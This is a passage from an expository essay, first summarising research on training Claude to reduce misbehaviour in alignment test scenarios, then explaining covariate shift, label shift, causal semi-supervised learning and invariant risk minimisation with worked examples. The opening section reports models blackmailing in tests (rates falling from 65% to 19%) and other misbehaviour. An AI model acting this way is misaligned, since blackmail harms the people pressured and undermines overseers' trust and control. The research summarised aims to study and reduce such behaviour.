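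Kutasov and colleagues do almost the reverse of inoculation, in which Tan and colleagues leave the instruction in the prompt so that it accounts for the bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues remove the instruction, so nothing in the prompt accounts for the good behaviour, and the model learns to behave that way by default.

Their most efficient dataset was less like the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI itself has no opportunity to do wrong. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this text did as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests, which had brought the rate down to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. The broader check is the more useful comparison, because a model could do well on the original tests by learning only how to handle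 similar situations.

| What the model trained on | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same, with more discussion of values and reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of the improved scenarios | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of answers | 19% |

It's unclear whether the reasons make the difference. Dataset size doesn't seem to explain it, since the researchers got similar results when they repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples each. The topic alone doesn't explain it either. Claude rewrote every answer in the advice dataset to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the rate was 19%, even though the dataset still contained the dilemmas. But the extra instructions and the rewriting could have changed more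 than the reasons, such as how cautious the answers were or how readily they deferred to people. An experiment that changed only the stated reasons, and kept the tone and advice the same, would provide better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the original model misbehaved because, in an unfamiliar role, it fell back on what it had learned from earlier text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. They think this is more likely than that training rewarded the misbehaviour by accident. In support, they found that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. These results fit the explanation,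 but the stories might have helped even if the misbehaviour had a different cause. The researchers aren't sure whether the stories need particular content or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work.

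## Whether inputs cause labels or labels cause inputs

A network's random seed, training settings and prompts affect which rule it learns, but which rule will be right after the data change depends on which part of the data-generating process changed. Even with one input and one label, the same new data can require opposite decisions, depending on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

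Suppose that in a clinic's records 10% of people are ill, and that 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy have a cough. Then 8% of people are ill and cough, and 18% are healthy and cough, so a coughing person has an 8/26, or 31%, chance of being ill. The clinic then starts serving a second town, where 50% of people cough but nobody has a diagnosis yet. How likely is a coughing person there to be ill?

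Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the new one. The two standard assumptions about how they differ are covariate shift and label shift, both of which appeared in the cows and camels example. Under covariate shift, $Q(x)$ differs from $P(x)$ but $Q(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)$. Under label shift, $Q(y)$ differs from $P(y)$ but $Q(x\mid y)=P(x\mid y)$.

Under covariate shift, the chance of illness given a cough is still 31%. Under label shift, it is 80%.

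### Weighting examples by their inputs

The correction for covariate shift comes from rewriting the risk on the new distribution as an average over the old one:

$$\sum_{x,y}Q(x,y)\,\mathrm{loss}(f(x),y)=\sum_{x,y}Q(x)P(y\mid x)\,\mathrm{loss}(f(x),y)=\sum_{x,y}\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x,y)\,\mathrm{loss}(f(x),y).$$

The first step uses the assumption that $P(y\mid x)$ hasn't changed, and the second multiplies and divides by $P(x)$. So one can run ERM on the old labelled data, weighting each example by $Q(x)/P(x)$, which requires only unlabelled inputs from the new source. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) traces this method to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. For the clinic, each person with a cough gets a weight of 0.50/0.26, or 1.92, and everyone else gets 0.50/0.74, or 0.68.

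The method requires $P(y\mid x)$ to stay the same and every input that can occur in the new data to have nonzero probability in the old data. If an input has zero probability in the old data, as a cow on sand would, computing its weight means dividing by zero.

Weighting doesn't change the 31%, because it multiplies the counts of ill and healthy coughers by the same number. Weighting matters when the rule is too simple to be right for every input. Suppose $y=x^2$, the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the new ones are spread evenly from 1 to 2. The best straight line for the training inputs is $y=2x-\tfrac23$. Weighting the training inputs by 0 below $x=1$ and by 2 above it changes the best line to $y=3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$. On the new inputs, the second line's mean squared error is one-sixteenth of the first line's.

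### Re-estimating how common each label is

Under label shift, illness produces coughs at the same rate as before, so the cough rate in the second town reveals how many people are ill. If that share is $q$, then

$$0.8q+0.2(1-q)=0.5,$$

which gives $q=0.5$. Bayes' rule then combines the new share with the old cough rates:

$$Q(\text{ill}\mid\text{cough})=\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.5}=0.8.$$

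This is easy because a cough is a yes-or-no variable. If the input is a chest X-ray, estimating $P(x\mid y)$ directly is very hard. Lipton and colleagues avoid this by replacing the input with a classifier's answer, $\hat y$. The answer depends only on the X-ray, so under label shift the classifier gives each answer equally often to ill people in both places, and likewise to healthy people. Therefore

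$$Q(\hat y)=\sum_y P(\hat y\mid y)\,Q(y).$$

The clinic can count the classifier's predictions on the new X-rays to get the left side of the equations, use held-out labelled data from the old source to get $P(\hat y\mid y)$, and then solve for $Q(y)$. It can then apply Bayes' rule or retrain with the weights $Q(y)/P(y)$, which in the cough example are 5 for ill people and 0.56 for healthy ones.

For the method to work, $P(x\mid y)$ must be the same in the training data and the new data, and every label in the new data must also occur in the training data. The confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer to each true label, must also be invertible so that the equations have only one solution.

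A classifier's accuracy does not determine whether it meets the third condition. At the clinic, the chance of illness is below 50% with or without a cough, so the classifier with the fewest training errors labels everyone healthy. It would do the same in any town, so counting its predictions doesn't help estimate how common the illness is there. Lipton and colleagues suggest using predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions in such cases.

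The estimate also gets worse as the labels become harder to distinguish. Any sampling error in the new cough rate is divided by 0.6, the difference between 80% and 20%. With 1,000 people, a standard error of 1.6 percentage points in the cough rate becomes 2.6 points in the share of ill people. If coughs occurred in 55% of the ill and 45% of the healthy, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error would be about 16 points.

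### Opposite decisions from the same data

Suppose the clinic treats anyone whose chance of illness is above 50%. The table gives the results for both assumptions and for a third possibility, in which illness is as common as before but quarry dust makes 7 in 15 healthy people (about 47%) cough.

| What changed | Share ill in the second town | Chance of illness given a cough | Chance given no cough | Whom to treat |
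|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 17% | 31% | 3% | Nobody |
| Label shift | 50% | 80% | 20% | Everyone who coughs |
| Dust makes healthy people cough | 10% | 16% | 4% | Nobody |

Choosing the wrong row more than doubles the error rate. If label shift occurred, treating nobody is the wrong decision for 50% of people, compared with 20% for treating the coughers. If covariate shift occurred, treating the coughers is wrong for 36%, compared with 17% for treating nobody.

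More unlabelled data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the cough rate is 50% in all three rows. But unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. If 90% of the second town coughed, the equation for $q$ would put the share of people who are ill at 117%, which is impossible. The check is stricter with several symptoms, because a single value of $q$ must then fit how often every combination of symptoms occurs. Unlabelled data can't rule out covariate shift in this way, because covariate shift allows any distribution of inputs.

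The two assumptions conflict only when the input leaves the label uncertain. In the cows and camels example, a cow shape always means "cow". If cows become more common, this remains true, so the change counts as both label shift and covariate shift.

### A mechanism and its cause

Schölkopf and colleagues propose using causal knowledge to choose between the corrections. They call a problem causal if the input causes the label and anticausal if the label causes the input. Predicting an illness from exposure to a chemical is causal, while predicting it from a cough is anticausal.

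Their main assumption is that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect, $P(\text{effect}\mid\text{cause})$, carries no information about the distribution of the cause, $P(\text{cause})$, so if one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change. For example, they suggest that the basic mechanism by which cells splice genetic transcripts may be stable across species, even though their genomes differ.

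In a causal problem, the two separate parts are $P(x)$ and $P(y\mid x)$. If $P(x)$ changes, the assumption gives us no reason to expect $P(y\mid x)$ to change too. When only $P(x)$ changes, this is called covariate shift. In an anticausal problem, the separate parts are $P(y)$ and $P(x\mid y)$, and a change in $P(y)$ alone is called label shift. Here $P(y\mid x)$ is derived from both parts by Bayes' rule rather than being a mechanism itself, so it usually changes when either part does.

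Illness causes coughs, so label shift is the more natural assumption for the clinic. But suppose the input were exposure to a toxic chemical, with the same numbers. In the first town, 26% of people are exposed, and 31% of those are ill. In the second town, 50% are exposed. The chemical should have the same effect on people in both towns, so 31% remains a sensible estimate of the share of exposed people in the second town who are ill.

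Knowing the causal direction isn't enough to tell which part of the process changed. The dusty town is an anticausal problem in which the mechanism changed, so label shift is false there. Covariate shift is also false there, and *Semi-Generative Modelling* (von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog, 2019) explains why. Dust and illness both cause coughing, so a cough is a common effect, like the car that won't start. Someone who coughs in a dusty town is less likely to be ill than someone who coughs elsewhere, because the dust could explain the cough. So assuming covariate shift when an outside influence changed the inputs implicitly treats those inputs as causes of the label.

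### When unlabelled data should help

Semi-supervised learning trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs, usually from the same source. The unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of $P(x)$. They can also improve the estimate of $P(y\mid x)$, but only if $P(x)$ contains information about it.

Exam scores cause people to pass or fail. If the examiners fixed the pass mark in advance, even a million unlabelled scores wouldn't help us find it. The scores might form two clumps, perhaps because the candidates come from two schools, but the pass mark could still be anywhere. When the label is a bird's species and the input is its wing length, the label affects the input. Unlabelled lengths may therefore form one clump per species, and one labelled bird from each clump can be enough to tell us which species it is.

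Many semi-supervised methods rely on assumptions that connect $P(x)$ with $P(y\mid x)$. Schölkopf (2019) points out in *Causality for Machine Learning* that one common assumption is that inputs in the same cluster share a label. Another is that few inputs lie near the boundary between labels. Both assumptions are natural when labels cause inputs.

Unlabelled inputs can also help when the input and the label share a cause. If different strains of a virus cause different rashes and different complications, clusters of similar rashes can reveal the strains, which helps predict the complications.

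Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, derive the negative half of the claim in a few lines. Let $\theta$ describe the distribution of the causes and $\psi$ the mechanism. When inputs are causes, the probability of the data is

$$P(\text{data}\mid\theta,\psi)=P(\text{all inputs}\mid\theta)\;P(\text{labels}\mid\text{labelled inputs},\psi).$$

The unlabelled inputs appear only in the first factor. If our prior beliefs about $\theta$ and $\psi$ are independent, they remain independent after we see the data, and only labelled examples affect what we believe about $\psi$.

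The result is different if the prior links the two. In one of Geiger and Kern's examples, $\theta$ is the average input and $\psi$ is the average amount that the mechanism adds to it. The prior gives both a mean of 0 and a correlation of 0.75. If unlimited unlabelled inputs reveal that $\theta$ is 1, the expected value of $\psi$ rises to 0.75, even without any labels. They stress that this information was already in the prior. Such a prior can be reasonable, for example if examiners set the pass mark so that 70% of candidates pass. The unlabelled scores then reveal the mark almost exactly, even though scores cause passes. The mechanism therefore carries information about the distribution of its cause, so the assumption of Schölkopf and colleagues is false in this case.

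In anticausal problems, labels cause inputs. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) cites an earlier result that if a particular measure of dependence is zero between the cause's distribution, $P(y)$, and the mechanism, $P(x\mid y)$, then it is positive between $P(x)$ and $P(y\mid x)$. So $P(x)$ should contain some information about $P(y\mid x)$.

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, work out how much the information could be worth. They assume that the form of the distributions is known and only some parameters are not. With $m$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled examples from the same source, the extra log loss from having to estimate the parameters shrinks in proportion to

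- $k/m$ in a causal problem with $k$ possible inputs, and
- $(k'+1)/(m+n)$ in an anticausal problem with $k'$ possible labels.

With two inputs, two labels, 100 labelled examples and 9,900 unlabelled ones, these expressions are 0.02 and 0.0003. They leave out constants, so their ratio is only a rough guide.

The second rate requires the unlabelled data to identify the parameters, and in the cough example they don't. Unlabelled records give only the overall cough rate, which can't determine both the share of people who are ill and the cough rates of the ill and the healthy. The correction for label shift worked because the old labelled records supplied those two cough rates. In the wing example, if each species has a normal distribution of lengths, unlimited unlabelled data determine both distributions, and labels are needed only to tell which species is which.

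Unlabelled inputs can still be useful in causal problems. In the example with $y=x^2$, they showed where the straight line needed to be accurate, but added no information about the curve.

### Sorting old experiments by causal direction

Schölkopf and colleagues tested their prediction by re-analysing published experiments on semi-supervised learning. They sorted the datasets into three groups. In the first, the inputs were mainly causes of the label. In the second, at least one input was an effect of the label or shared a hidden cause with it. The third group contained the datasets they couldn't classify.

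One set of experiments tested self-training with six kinds of classifier on 26 classification datasets. In self-training, a classifier labels some of the unlabelled inputs itself and then trains on them as well. Self-training reduced errors on several of the anticausal or confounded datasets, but didn't significantly reduce them on the causal ones. Only three datasets were causal, so this is weak evidence that unlabelled data don't help in causal problems.

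The regression experiments, where the label is a number, were more balanced. Of 31 datasets, Schölkopf and colleagues considered seven anticausal and nine causal. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether improvements outweighed deteriorations.

| Group | Datasets | p-value for a difference from using unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | 7 | 0.0156 |
| Causal | 9 | 0.6523 |

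All seven anticausal datasets improved, which gives the smallest p-value this test can produce with seven datasets, $2/2^7$, or 0.0156. The high p-value for the causal group doesn't show that the benefit was zero, and finding a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't test whether the two groups differ.

The sorting is the bigger concern. Schölkopf and colleagues call it subjective, and about half of the regression datasets fitted neither group. They sorted the datasets before analysing the results, and Schölkopf recalls that the prediction came before the re-analysis, which makes it less likely that they fitted the theory to the results. But they knew what the theory predicted when they sorted the datasets, so it would be better if people who didn't know the hypothesis did the sorting.

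### Evidence from language data

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) later re-analysed many more published results, all from language tasks, and sorted them by whether the input or the label came first. Summarising an article is a causal task because someone writes the summary after reading the article. Recognising the sentiment of a review is anticausal because the writer's opinion comes before the review.

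Unlabelled data improved performance by an average of 0.04 percentage points across 55 causal results and 1.70 points across 50 anticausal ones (p = 0.011 for the difference). This supports the prediction and, unlike the regression analysis, directly tests the difference between the groups. But the standard deviation in the causal group was 4.23 points, so some results were large gains or losses even though the average was near zero. The p-value was also calculated as if the results were independent, which is doubtful if several concern the same task. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias and uneven research effort across tasks could have affected the comparison.

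They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places through the alphabet. Doing this twice restores the original, so the cipher alone is the same in both directions. They then scrambled whichever text was meant to be the effect, for example by hiding or inserting words, and trained models to translate in both directions. The scores are in BLEU, a measure of overlap with the correct text.

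| Cause and effect | Task | Score with labelled data only | Gain from unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English causes cipher | Predict the effect | 19.20 | 1.84 |
| English causes cipher | Predict the cause | 7.75 | 38.02 |
| Cipher causes English | Predict the effect | 17.08 | 4.05 |
| Cipher causes English | Predict the cause | 7.97 | 38.01 |

The large gains follow the causal direction whichever text is the cause, but there may be a more specific explanation. The models learned from unlabelled text by restoring sentences that the training program had damaged. Predicting the cause also requires restoring damaged text, so this practice may have helped. Semi-supervised methods without this step would make a better test.

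With labelled data only, predicting the effect was easier. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) proposes a related way to find the causal direction, based on neural networks learning faster when they predict an effect from its cause than the reverse.

Jin and colleagues also tested the independence assumption itself on translations. If the original text and the translation process carry no information about each other, describing the original first and then the translation should take fewer bits than the reverse. This was true in five of six datasets, although a result at least that good would occur by chance 11% of the time. They note that the assumption can fail even when the causal direction is clear, for instance if a teacher adapts a question to the student who will answer it.

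### Who supplied the label?

The same inputs can belong to a causal or an anticausal problem, depending on where the labels come from. Schölkopf and colleagues use handwritten digits as an example of an anticausal problem, because the intention to write a 7 causes the movements that produce the image. But if the label is an annotator's reading of the finished image, the image causes the label. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) counts labels that people add after seeing the input as effects of the input. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) lists datasets of coloured and rotated digits as anticausal.

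The distinction matters mainly for ambiguous marks, since the writer's intention and the annotator's reading nearly always agree when a digit is clearly written. Suppose 2% of intended 1s and 1% of intended 7s look like a particular mark. If people write both digits equally often, the writer of that mark meant a 7 one time in three. An annotator who sees it might also call it a 7 one time in three.

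Suppose the post office starts sorting mail for a district whose postcodes contain nine times as many 7s as 1s. The chance that the writer of the ambiguous mark intended a 7 rises to 9/11, or 82%. But an annotator who sees the mark alone, without knowing the district, will still call it a 7 one time in three. Label shift is therefore the right assumption for predicting the writer's intention, while covariate shift is right for predicting the annotation. The post office needs the intention to deliver the letter, so it should use the correction for label shift. That correction could still give wrong results if the only training labels came from annotators, because it would start from their readings.

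Language tasks have the same ambiguity. Jin and colleagues point out that predicting the intent behind a message is anticausal if the writer stated the intent before writing, but causal if someone else inferred it from the text. Question answering is causal when people write answers to existing questions, and anticausal when they write questions to fit existing answers. Jin and colleagues recommend recording the causal direction when collecting language data, since datasets often mix both directions.

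### Causes and effects together

Many problems have inputs on both sides of the label. A doctor might predict a disease from risk factors, which help cause it, and symptoms, which it causes. von Kügelgen and colleagues study the case in which the risk factors affect the symptoms only through the disease. Write $c$ for the risk factors and $s$ for the symptoms. Then

$$P(y\mid c,s)=\frac{P(y\mid c)\,P(s\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}P(y'\mid c)\,P(s\mid y')}.$$

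The distribution of the risk factors does not appear in this formula. So if only that distribution changes, covariate shift holds for the risk factors and symptoms together, even though the symptoms are effects of the label.

This can change the answer for the clinic. Suppose that in both towns, 55% of people who live with an infected person are ill, compared with 5% of everyone else. If 10% of people in the first town and 90% in the second live with an infected person, then 10% and 50% of people are ill overall, as before.

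| What the clinic knows | Chance of illness, first town | Chance of illness, second town |
|---|---|---|
| Person coughs | 31% | 80% |
| Person coughs and lives with an infected person | 83% | 83% |
| Person coughs and doesn't live with one | 17% | 17% |

If the clinic records only coughs, it needs to correct for label shift. If it also records who lives with an infected person, it can keep the rule it learned in the first town. The choice of inputs can therefore determine which kind of shift occurs.

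Recording dust would similarly help in the town with the quarry. Dust and the illness both cause coughing, though dust doesn't cause the illness. Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, call such a variable a spouse of the label and include it among the useful inputs. They argue that unlabelled data about the spouse alone don't improve predictions, but unlabelled data about both the spouse and the shared effect can. For instance, a list of dusty streets wouldn't help predict illness, but the cough rates on dusty and clean streets might.

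Moore and colleagues use a known causal graph to generate extra labelled examples, and report that this improves predictions on simulated and real data. This suggests that causal knowledge can be useful, but their experiments don't directly test the prediction that unlabelled data help only in some causal directions.

The method of von Kügelgen and colleagues uses unlabelled data to learn how symptoms depend on risk factors. Risk factors affect symptoms through the disease, so this relationship contains information about both how risk factors cause the disease and how the disease causes symptoms. On a simulated lung cancer dataset with eight labelled examples, adding 256 unlabelled ones reduced the error from 23.2% to 20.8%.

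Results on real protein measurements were less consistent. On the easier of two datasets, their method performed best with four labelled examples, but with 16, methods that did not use the causal graph did better. They suggest that another protein, which their model left out, was a common cause of the measured ones. That would violate their assumption that the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in the others.

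## What stays the same across environments

The corrections for covariate shift and label shift both require prior knowledge of what causes what. If the training data come from several environments and each example's environment is recorded, one can instead check which relations between inputs and label held in all the environments, and rely on those.

This could work because a mechanism often survives changes elsewhere in the process. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate it with a program of three lines:

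$$X_1 := N_1,\qquad Y := X_1+N_2,\qquad X_2 := Y+N_3.$$

For example, $X_1$ could be rainfall, $Y$ the height of a river, and $X_2$ the reading on a gauge in the water. The noise terms are independent. $N_3$ has variance 1, while $N_1$ and $N_2$ each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best linear rules for predicting $Y$ have these coefficients.

| Inputs used | Variance 10 | Variance 20 |
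|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1 | 1 |
| Gauge | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.091 for rainfall, 0.909 for the gauge | 0.048 for rainfall, 0.952 for the gauge |

Only the rule based on rainfall is the same in both environments, but it is much less accurate. Its mean squared error in the first environment is 10, compared with 0.91 for the rule that uses both inputs, so ignoring a working gauge makes the predictions worse. If the gauge breaks and reads a million, however, the rule that uses both inputs gives about 909,000 for the river, while the rainfall rule's prediction doesn't change.

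Arjovsky and colleagues consider every change to the program that leaves the expected value of the label given its direct causes as it was, keeps the label's noise within a finite range and creates no causal loops. Over all such changes, the rule with the smallest worst-case error is the one that uses only the label's direct causes. (An invariant feature doesn't have to be a cause, though. If a person names the animals in photographs, the animal causes both the shape in the picture and the name.)

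*Against All Likelihood* (2026) observes that probability belongs to a single distribution, whereas "invariance is a property across distributions". Pooling the environments merges their distributions into one, which loses information about what is invariant across them.

### From the principle to a penalty

Peters and colleagues had already used this idea to search for sets of variables whose relation to the label is stable. A photograph has no such list of variables, only pixels. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, therefore learns a representation $\Phi$, a function that turns the input into features, together with a classifier $w$ that turns the features into a prediction. It solves

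$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the risk in environment $e$. The constraint means that nobody could improve the classifier for one environment by refitting it there on the same features. For the cows and camels, a representation that keeps the ground violates this, because grass is stronger evidence of a cow in some environments than in others.

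Checking the constraint exactly would mean refitting the classifier in every environment each time $\Phi$ changes, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. The obvious penalty, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment, works poorly because it can grow as $\Phi$ removes more of the gauge reading. If $\Phi$ shrinks the reading to a thousandth of its size, the best classifier multiplies it by about a thousand to compensate, so the distance is huge even though the representation has almost eliminated the gauge. The distance vanishes only when $\Phi$ shrinks the reading to exactly zero.

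They use the slope of the risk instead, since the slope is zero at a minimum. One problem remains, which is that shrinking $\Phi$ and enlarging $w$ to match leaves the predictions alone but can make the penalty as small as you like. So they fix $w$ at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ be the whole rule:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

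The penalty is positive if multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in some environment. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to ordinary error.

Their main experiment used coloured versions of the MNIST digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The digit's shape matches the label in 75% of images in all three environments.

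We can compute the penalty by coding the labels, shapes and colours as 1 or −1 and taking half the squared error as the loss. A rule that outputs $c$ times one feature then has slope $c(c-m_e)$, where $m_e$ is how often the feature matches the label minus how often it doesn't. For shape, $m_e$ is 0.5 in both environments, so $c=0.5$ makes both slopes zero. For colour, $m_e$ is 0.6 and 0.8, and the best single choice for the pooled data is $c=0.7$, with slopes of 0.07 and −0.07. Summed over both environments, the risk is 0.75 for the shape rule and 0.51 for the colour rule, so ERM selects the colour rule. The squared slopes of the colour rule add up to only 0.0098, so $\lambda$ has to be about 25 before the shape rule has the lower total of risk and penalty.

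In the experiment, a neural network trained with ERM got 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images right. With the IRM penalty, it got 70.8% and 66.9% right. A network that saw only grey images got 73.0% of the test images right, and no rule based on shape can be expected to beat 75%. The comparison between ERM and IRM is somewhat biased in favor of IRM. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that the original researchers used accuracy in the test environment to choose the settings for IRM but not for ERM.

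### The same table from two processes

The coloured digits come with a record of each image's environment. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) examines the case without such a record. It describes two processes, each with two binary features and a binary label whose values are equally common. In both processes, the data are split equally between two environments.

- In the shape process, the label matches the shape 75% of the time in both environments. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
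- In the colour process, the label matches the colour 85% of the time in both environments. The shape matches the label 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

In each environment, whether one feature matches the label is independent of whether the other does, so we can multiply the percentages.

| Which features match the label | Shape process, two environments | Pooled | Colour process, two environments | Pooled |
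|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60%, 67.5% | 63.75% | 68%, 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 15%, 7.5% | 11.25% | 12%, 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 20%, 22.5% | 21.25% | 17%, 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither | 5%, 2.5% | 3.75% | 3%, 4.5% | 3.75% |

The pooled columns are identical, so no one can tell the two processes apart from pooled data alone. Suppose that in a new environment the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. A rule that follows colour is right 10% of the time under the shape process and 85% under the colour process. A rule that follows shape is right 75% of the time under the shape process and 10% under the colour process. Tossing a coin whenever the features disagree doesn't help much, since it is right 42.5% of the time under the shape process and 47.5% under the colour process.

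The two processes are easy to distinguish when the data from each environment are kept separate. Under the shape process, the match rate for colour rises by 10 points from one environment to the other, while the rate for shape stays the same. Under the colour process, the rate for shape falls by 10 points and the rate for colour stays the same. With 1,000 examples from each environment, a change of 10 points is at least five times its standard error.

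An algorithm could split the pooled data into groups that look like environments, but which feature looks invariant depends on the split. If it groups the examples by whether the colour matches the label, colour is right 100% of the time in one group and 0% in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both (63.75/85 and 11.25/15), so shape looks invariant. If it groups them by whether the shape matches the label, colour is right 85% of the time in both groups, so colour looks invariant. The algorithm could make either split whichever process generated the data.

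Lin and colleagues tested this with images. They used the ordinary coloured digits for the shape process and built a matching dataset for the colour process. They compared ERM and IRM with two methods that don't need a record of the environments. One, EIIL, trains a model with ERM, uses its errors to divide the data into environments, and then looks for what is invariant across them. The other, learning from failure, gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. In the test environment, the spurious feature matched the label 10% of the time.

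| Method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy, shape invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

ERM had a training accuracy of 86% on both datasets. It relied mainly on colour, the better predictor in the pooled data, which was right only when colour was invariant. EIIL assumes that whatever ERM relies on is spurious, so it did well when shape was invariant and badly when colour was. To someone who saw only the column for shape, EIIL would seem to give the benefit of IRM without requiring known environments.

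### What can replace a record of the environments

Lin and colleagues prove that the example generalizes. For any pooled distribution with spurious features that are related to the label, another process produces the same distribution but has different invariant features, including at least one that was spurious in the original process. The proof uses the percentile construction that Mooij and colleagues used to reverse a causal direction. It first generates the label from the spurious feature, then generates the old invariant feature from both. As with causal direction, an assumption that rules out complicated mechanisms could distinguish the two processes.

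Extra information about each example can also break it. Call this information $Z$. It might be the date or place of a photograph. The method that Lin and colleagues propose, ZIN, learns a way $\rho$ of dividing the examples into groups, but $\rho$ can use only $Z$. It looks for the division that makes the current features look as unstable as possible, and for features that remain stable even so. Write $H(Y\mid\cdot)$ for the uncertainty about the label that remains once something is known. They prove that the method finds the invariant features $X_v$ if two conditions hold, along with some technical assumptions:

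- $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$ for every division $\rho$, so once we know the invariant features, the group adds nothing about the label.
- For every spurious feature $X_s$, some division makes $H(Y\mid X_s,\rho(Z))$ smaller than $H(Y\mid X_s)$ by at least a fixed amount, so the feature's relation to the label differs between groups.

These conditions are also close to necessary. If the first fails, the method drops some invariant features, and if the second fails, it keeps some spurious ones. A direct cause or effect of the label can't serve as $Z$, because it contains information about the label that the invariant features lack. A grouping that may depend on each example's own label, which is the kind EIIL uses, can't serve as $Z$ either.

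Two experiments on real data illustrate the conditions. The first was to recognise smiling faces in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. When $Z$ was a single annotation, such as whether the person looked young, accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as for ERM. With seven annotations it was 67.3%, and IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender itself. The second was to identify land cover in Africa after training on satellite data from elsewhere. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower figure for climate to a violation of the first condition, since climate is informative about land cover.

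Someone still has to know something about the process, but it can be less than the full causal graph. It may be enough to know that the date of a photograph does not affect what a cow looks like.

### When the environments are too few

Even a perfect record of the environments helps only if they differ in the right ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a spurious feature can look invariant when the factors behind it don't vary across environments. If every training photograph comes from a country where cows graze on grass, grass will predict cows in every environment and so appear to be an invariant feature.

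*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how many environments IRM needs in a model where the label shifts the average of every feature and the noise is normal. The shift is the same in every environment for invariant features and depends on the environment for $d$ others. If the observed input is a linear mixture of all these features, and the environments are not degenerate, IRM finds the best invariant rule when there are more than $d$ environments. With $d$ or fewer, the solution with the lowest training risk uses features that aren't invariant.

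Suppose, for example, that two measurements of the background average 2 and 1 for cows in one country, and 1 and 2 in another. For camels the averages have the opposite sign, and each measurement has independent noise with variance 1. Neither measurement is invariant, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries, so it passes the test. A rule based on the sum misclassifies 1.7% of the animals. If a measurement of shape averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with the same noise, a rule based on shape misclassifies 16%. Nothing in IRM therefore excludes the sum. In a country where the background averages switch signs, the rule based on the sum misclassifies 98%.

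A third country where both measurements average 2 for cows would show that the combination is not invariant, because no weighted sum of the two would be the same in all three countries. In general, each environment adds one equation and each background feature adds one unknown, so when there are at least as many unknowns as equations, some combination usually looks invariant. The coloured digits have two environments and one spurious feature, so they have more equations than unknowns, but a collection of photographs might have five environments and thousands of background features.

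If the input is a nonlinear mixture of the features, the guarantee based on the number of environments no longer holds. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that uses only invariant features for inputs near the training environments and all the features everywhere else. This is like the grue rule, except that the switch depends on distance instead of time. Their bound implies that with 1,000 environmental features, such a rule can differ from the best invariant one on fewer than one training example in ten trillion, and its penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, it gives the same answers as ERM on nearly every input, and if the correlations have reversed strongly enough, it is wrong more than 90% of the time. The proof shows that the objective allows such a rule, but not how often training a real network would produce one.

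Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which comes from replacing the constraint with the slope and remains when more environments of the same kind are added. Suppose shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table shows each method's output, in the direction that the shape indicates, and its loss as the match rate for colour changes.

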